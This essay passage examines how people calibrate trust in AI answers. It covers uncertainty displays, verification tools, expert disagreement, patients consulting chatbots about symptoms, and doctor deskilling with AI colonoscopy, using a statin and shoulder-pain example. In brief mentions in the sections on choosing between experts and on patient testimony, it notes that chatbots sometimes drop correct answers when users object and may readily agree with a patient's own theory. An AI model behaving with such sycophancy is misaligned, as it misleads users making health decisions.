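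Interviews with eight people suggest that confidence labels have little effect partly because people interpret them differently. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was accurate, and some as how much of it came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during their interview.

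In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) studied decisions by asking 192 people eight hard medical questions with two possible answers each. An AI had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants could follow links or search the web, and three of the four groups saw some measure of the AI's uncertainty.

| Uncertainty shown | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Final accuracy |
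|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Highlighting on uncertain words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but there is no sign that any of the displays helped. Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often overall. Scores for each step reduced the estimated rate of clicking links to check the AI's answers from 56% to 32%, and participants may have treated the display as a substitute for checking. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the displays failed partly because the AI was often overconfident when it was wrong.

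The group that saw no uncertainty could partly tell right answers from wrong ones. They rejected 48.3% of wrong answers and 17.3% of right ones, a ratio of about 2.8. By the rule above, rejecting answers at that ratio beats always following the AI only if the AI is right less than about 74% of the time. The AI in the trial was right half the time, so rejecting some of its answers helped people considerably. If they rejected answers at the same rates with an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would score about 79%, 11 points lower than if they always followed it.

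Accurate confidence scores may also fail to help. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which people followed high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones but did not make better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

### Giving people a way to check

In Liao and Sundar's experiment with an AI health assistant, a warning icon made no difference, and only people who pressed a verification button trusted the information less. Some participants had to press the button, and McVerry reports that nearly half of those who could choose also pressed it.

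This shows that checking can expose a false answer, which a general warning did not do. But the assistant's information was always false, so a tool that made people doubt everything would have looked just as good. To find out whether the button helps people tell true answers from false ones, researchers would have to include true answers and see whether checking them raised people's trust, or at least didn't lower it.

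The quality of the check matters too. *Fact-checking information generated by a large language model* (2023) gave some participants the option of seeing an AI's verdicts on political news headlines. Those who chose to see them were more likely to believe false headlines, but no more likely to believe true ones. The model is old and participants decided for themselves whether to see the verdicts, so this doesn't show how today's checkers affect belief. But if a verification button sends an answer to another fallible AI, users still have to decide whether to trust that AI.

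Payment and feedback together improved discrimination in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but few everyday questions come with either. Discrimination seems to improve when people get new information about the particular answer, or the means and motive to find it. General warnings, and obstacles that add no information, mostly change how much people rely on AI, and if the AI is usually right, they make people miss some of its right answers.

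### Whether individuals can calibrate their trust

Even with good tools, an individual may not be able to keep her trust calibrated, because AI's ability varies from one kind of question to another. In principle, she should set her trust separately for each kind, which Lee and See call functional specificity, but that requires a separate record for each. If the woman needs 100 checked answers to judge the chatbot on one kind of question, she needs 1,000 to judge it on ten.

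Models also change faster than most people could collect such records. Temporal specificity requires her to adjust her trust when a new model arrives, but she may not know that the model has changed, or whether the new one is better at her kind of question. Raees and Papangelis note that few experiments study how reliance develops over time, so there is little evidence on how quickly people adjust.

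As models improve, their errors become rarer and harder to learn from. A chatbot that is wrong 3% of the time has about a 19% chance of making no more than one mistake in 100 answers, so a user could easily take it for one that is wrong 1% of the time. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern people can learn, from random ones, which don't. They say that if all the errors are random, people should always follow an AI that performs better than they do on average and never follow one that performs worse. Calibrated trust would then lead to the same decisions as preemption.

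When an AI rarely makes mistakes, people also have less to gain from telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Someone who always follows an AI that is right 99% of the time is wrong on only one question in 100. If that one mistake could be ruinous, she would do better to check whenever the stakes are high than to wait until an answer looks suspicious.

Defenders of calibrated trust can reply that individuals don't have to measure reliability themselves. Lee and See point out that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the profession, without knowing how able any particular engineer is. An independent testing body could provide a similar basis for trusting AI. On 10,000 suitable questions, a model that is wrong 3% of the time would make about 300 mistakes and one that is wrong 1% of the time would make about 100, so the body would hardly ever confuse the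 two. It could test separate fields and repeat the tests whenever a company changed its model.

Some evidence suggests that people can use such information. In the hotel review experiment, participants did best when they saw the AI's accuracy along with its verdict. Guo and colleagues found that these participants also had less discrimination loss than those who saw a heatmap of the words behind the verdict.

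This reply largely answers the objections about uneven ability, changing models and the difficulty of counting rare errors. But institutions can vouch for AI only if they have access to the models people actually use, test them on questions like those people ask, and have no stake in the result. Users would also have to defer to the testers, though examining one tester's methods and interests is easier than testing every model oneself. And even if a tester certified that a chatbot is right about 97% of painting jobs, the woman would not know whether this house is among the other 3%, so she would still have to mention the damp wall.

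## Health questions: the AI, the doctor and the patient's own experience

Medicine has long had institutions that vouch for its experts, but many patients now also consult a chatbot, and they have their own experience to go on. Suppose the woman with the house is 58 and has had one bad shoulder for years. Two months after she starts taking a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, both her shoulders begin to ache. She blames the statin, but her doctor thinks she strained her shoulders painting. A chatbot suggests polymyalgia rheumatica, an inflammatory illness that mainly affects people over 50.

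### Choosing between two experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. Novices have to look for evidence about the experts, because they have no opinions of their own on the subject or don't trust the ones they have. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, the experts' interests, and their track records.

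The woman can rarely judge medical arguments directly, since she can't check their premises, but she can see whether the doctor and the chatbot can answer each other's arguments. If she tells her doctor what the chatbot suggested and he explains why it doesn't fit her symptoms, that is some evidence that he knows more about such cases. If he has no answer, that is slight evidence that he doesn't. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may show only polish, and chatbots reply this way whether or not they are right. They also sometimes abandon a correct answer when a user objects, so a chatbot backing down is weaker evidence of a mistake than the doctor backing down.

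The agreement of other experts helps only if they might have caught a mistake. On Goldman's analysis, once one doctor believes a diagnosis, a second doctor's agreement adds support only if

Pr(second agrees | first believes it, and it is true) > Pr(second agrees | first believes it, and it is false)

If a second doctor agrees with the first 80% of the time, whether the first is right or wrong, the second opinion is no evidence of who is right. A second doctor who examines the patient's shoulders afresh therefore provides more evidence than one who only reads the first doctor's notes. If a doctor got his answer by asking the same chatbot the patient used, his agreement would be no check on the chatbot's answer.

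Patients can easily look up a doctor's credentials, but a chatbot's are hard to interpret. Chatbots can pass medical licensing exams, but an exam score does not replace the years of supervised work with patients that a doctor's license also requires.

A source's interests are sometimes easy to discover as well. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A patient can ask whether a clinic sells the treatment it recommends. A chatbot's maker probably doesn't care whether she takes statins, but it benefits if she likes the answers and comes back.

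Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Most people can't predict an eclipse, but on the day they can all see whether the astronomer was right. Patients seldom get such a clear result, because many illnesses go away on their own and few people have the same illness often enough to compare doctors. The published scores for chatbots are mostly for exam questions. The woman can check credentials, look for obvious conflicts of interest and get a fresh second opinion, but she probably won't have the track records she most needs.

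*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, questioning whether novices can reliably get from doubt to a better justified judgment in this way. Even if they can't, she still has to decide whether to take the pill tomorrow.

### What patients know about themselves

The woman also has evidence that the doctor and the chatbot can get only from her. She knows that her shoulders hurt, when they hurt most, and that this ache is different from her usual one. A doctor who has met her twice doesn't know what is normal for her, and a chatbot has no information about her beyond what she types.

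In a 2014 article on epistemic injustice in healthcare, the philosophers Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd argued that health professionals often give patients' testimony too little weight. They drew on two ideas from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. A patient suffers testimonial injustice if a doctor believes her less because of a prejudice, for example that ill people are too emotional to be reliable. She suffers hermeneutical injustice if people lack shared concepts for what she is going through, so she can't make herself understood.

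Critics think such charges often go too far. A doctor who doubts a claim because the evidence is against it is not prejudiced. Writing about psychiatry in 2023, Brent Kious, Benjamin Lewis and Scott Kim accepted that the risk is real but argued that most of the accusations are unfounded and that changing clinical practice in response could do harm.

Carel and Kidd's argument is very persuasive for reports of what an illness feels like, but less so for claims about what caused it, because a patient can't observe a cause the way she observes a pain. Chatbots may make the opposite mistake to dismissive doctors. If a patient opens by saying that the pills are hurting her, a model that tends to agree with its users may accept her explanation too readily.

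People can easily confuse the two kinds of claim when they report side effects. SAMSON, a British trial published in 2020, recruited 60 people who had given up statins because of side effects. Over a year, they spent four months on statins, four on identical dummy pills and four without pills, in random order. Their average symptom score, out of 100, was 8.0 without pills, 15.4 on dummy pills and 16.3 on statins. They were right that they felt worse on statins, but about nine-tenths of the increase also occurred on dummy pills. Statins could still harm a few people without the average showing it.

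Recoveries are just as hard to interpret. Goldman says novices can verify an expert's advice by watching a treatment work, provided the patient gets better faster than untreated patients do. One patient can't make that comparison. People also tend to seek help when they feel worst, so they would often feel better a week later whatever they took. The woman noticed that her shoulders improved over a weekend when she forgot her pills, but she also wasn't painting then, so her doctor's theory predicts the same improvement.

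### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

Many people now take questions like hers to a chatbot. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report a June Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults. Of all adults, 28% had used a chatbot to get health information quickly, 25% to find out what was causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments and 22% to get information at little or no cost. Pew's question-by-question results show that 29% of those asked had used one to help decide whether to see a doctor, which works out to about 15% of all adults.

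Nearly all the people who used chatbots for health found the information at least somewhat helpful, but most had no way to find out whether they would have made better decisions without the chatbot.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 1,298 people in the UK read descriptions of medical problems and imagined having them at home. They said which conditions might be responsible and chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some had to use an AI model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The others used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

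Given the full descriptions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better at choosing an action than people without the models, and worse at naming conditions.

The correct information got lost in two places. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, partly because people left out symptoms. The opening message was incomplete in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Participants then failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct, compared with 39% of the conditions in participants'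 final answers.

The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Participants would have done better by pasting in the whole description and copying the model's answer. Real patients have no such description and have to work out which of their symptoms matter, which is why doctors ask questions. But people know their own bodies better than they know a stranger's from a paragraph, so the trial may exaggerate how much patients leave out.

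The data come from August to October 2024, and today's models are much more capable. Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound on performance. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but higher exam scores wouldn't show this. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about an illness while people using it scored below 20% on the corresponding scenario. Tests in which another AI played the patient also predicted real people's results poorly. To be useful to patients, a model's track record has to come from trials with people.

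People may also fail to notice when the answer itself is poor. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, showed 300 people replies to real medical questions from an online health service. Doctors wrote some of the replies and an AI model wrote the others. Participants could not tell which were which, identifying the source correctly 50% to 53% of the time. They rated the AI's less accurate replies about as highly as the doctors' replies and were about as willing to follow them.

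Some of the "less accurate" AI replies may have been incomplete rather than wrong. Four physicians marked each AI reply as accurate with a yes, a maybe or a no, and a reply with one yes and three maybes counted as low accuracy. The doctors' replies were also short messages to strangers, averaging 47 words, so the experiment doesn't show how a chatbot compares with a doctor who can examine the patient. It does show that people can't judge medical advice well by reading it. One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. The AI said the surgery might help. Both answers sound reasonable to someone who doesn't know the cause.

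### Whether doctors lose skill by using AI

Doctors use AI too, often with good results. In *Augmentation or erosion*, Sánchez (2026) reviews a Swedish trial of breast screening with almost 106,000 women. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and reduced the work of reading scans by 44%. A patient might reasonably prefer a doctor who has this help. But if doctors come to depend on it, their unaided judgment could get worse.

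Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for signs of lost skill among doctors at four Polish clinics. A colonoscopy is a camera examination of the bowel, and one of its main purposes is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had been in practice for an average of nearly 28 years.

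In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI (145 of 648). The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. He also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, though they might change their habits.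 Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest drops, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

The study's figures give two more reasons for caution. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before. And even with AI switched on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. The busier schedule or a change in patients could explain lower rates both with and without AI. But doctors who had become less watchful might also have missed more with AI on, so the lower rate with AI doesn't rule out a loss of skill.

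van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that AI changed how the doctors worked but think "skill reallocation" describes it better. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practice that part less and pay more attention to others. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills needed when the AI fails, and they recommend regular practice without it. That is sensible advice, but the Polish study didn't show that the doctors had improved at anything else. Budzyń and two of his coauthors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

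A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this difference almost disappeared after adjusting for which doctor did each examination.

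The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any loss may be a temporary drop in attention. The studies also counted different things, and several of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did few examinations in the last phase. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American after the first one that more studies were needed to confirm the effect.

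A doctor's loss of unaided skill may matter little to a patient if the doctor always has working AI. It matters more if the system fails, or if the patient wants the doctor's opinion as a check on an AI, because a doctor who has stopped looking for what the AI misses gives a less useful second opinion.

### Three answers about two sore shoulders

The woman told her doctor only that her shoulders ached. The chatbot asked about mornings, and she said she is stiff for more than an hour after waking, which is typical of polymyalgia. Suppose the doctor's opinion was reasonable given what he knew, and that such stiffness is much more likely with polymyalgia than with the other explanations. The invented figures below show how much one missing fact can matter.

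| Explanation | Chance before counting the stiffness | Chance of such stiffness if the explanation is right | Chance after counting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painting (the doctor) | 80% | 5% | 40% |
| The pills (the woman) | 15% | 10% | 15% |
| Polymyalgia (the chatbot) | 5% | 90% | 45% |

On the total evidence view, she should now consider polymyalgia slightly more likely than a strain, but she shouldn't fully accept anyone's answer. Her own theory is no more likely than before. The weekend without pills is only weak evidence for it, because she wasn't painting then either.

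Under preemption, she should set aside her theory about the pills if a better judge has already considered her reasons for it. Preemption doesn't determine which of two disagreeing authorities she should follow. On Grundmann's version, though, the doctor's answer can't replace a reason he hasn't heard, so she should tell him about the stiffness, ask again, and believe what he then says.

Lange would tell the patient not to defer to the chatbot for now, because a comparably reliable authority disagrees with it. Philosophers who deny that an AI can be an authority would let her use its suggestion as a reason to question the doctor, but they would leave the diagnosis to him, since he can examine her and has to answer for his mistakes.

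Calibrating trust means asking what each source is good at. The models in Bean's trial were much better at naming possible conditions than at choosing what to do. If the same is true of her chatbot, she should take polymyalgia seriously as a possibility but be more careful with its advice on whether to stop the pills. Bjarnason, who distrusts self-experiments, would tell her not to rely on that weekend at all.

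All of them could agree that she should go back to the doctor, who can order blood tests for inflammation and muscle damage. Suppose the inflammation test comes back normal, as it would in only 5% of people with polymyalgia but 95% of people whose symptoms have either of the other causes. The chances become about 70% for painting, 26% for the pills and 4% for polymyalgia. If the muscle test is also normal, the pills become somewhat less likely but aren't ruled out.

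The doctor still says it is the painting. If he gives only that answer, she should believe it under preemption, but under the total evidence view she can still suspect the pills somewhat. If he says he is about 70% sure, she can adopt his confidence along with his answer, and the two views hardly differ. She could then ask whether it would be safe to stop the statin for a few weeks and then restart it, painting as usual throughout. That would be a better test of her theory than the weekend was, though she would still know when she was taking the pills.
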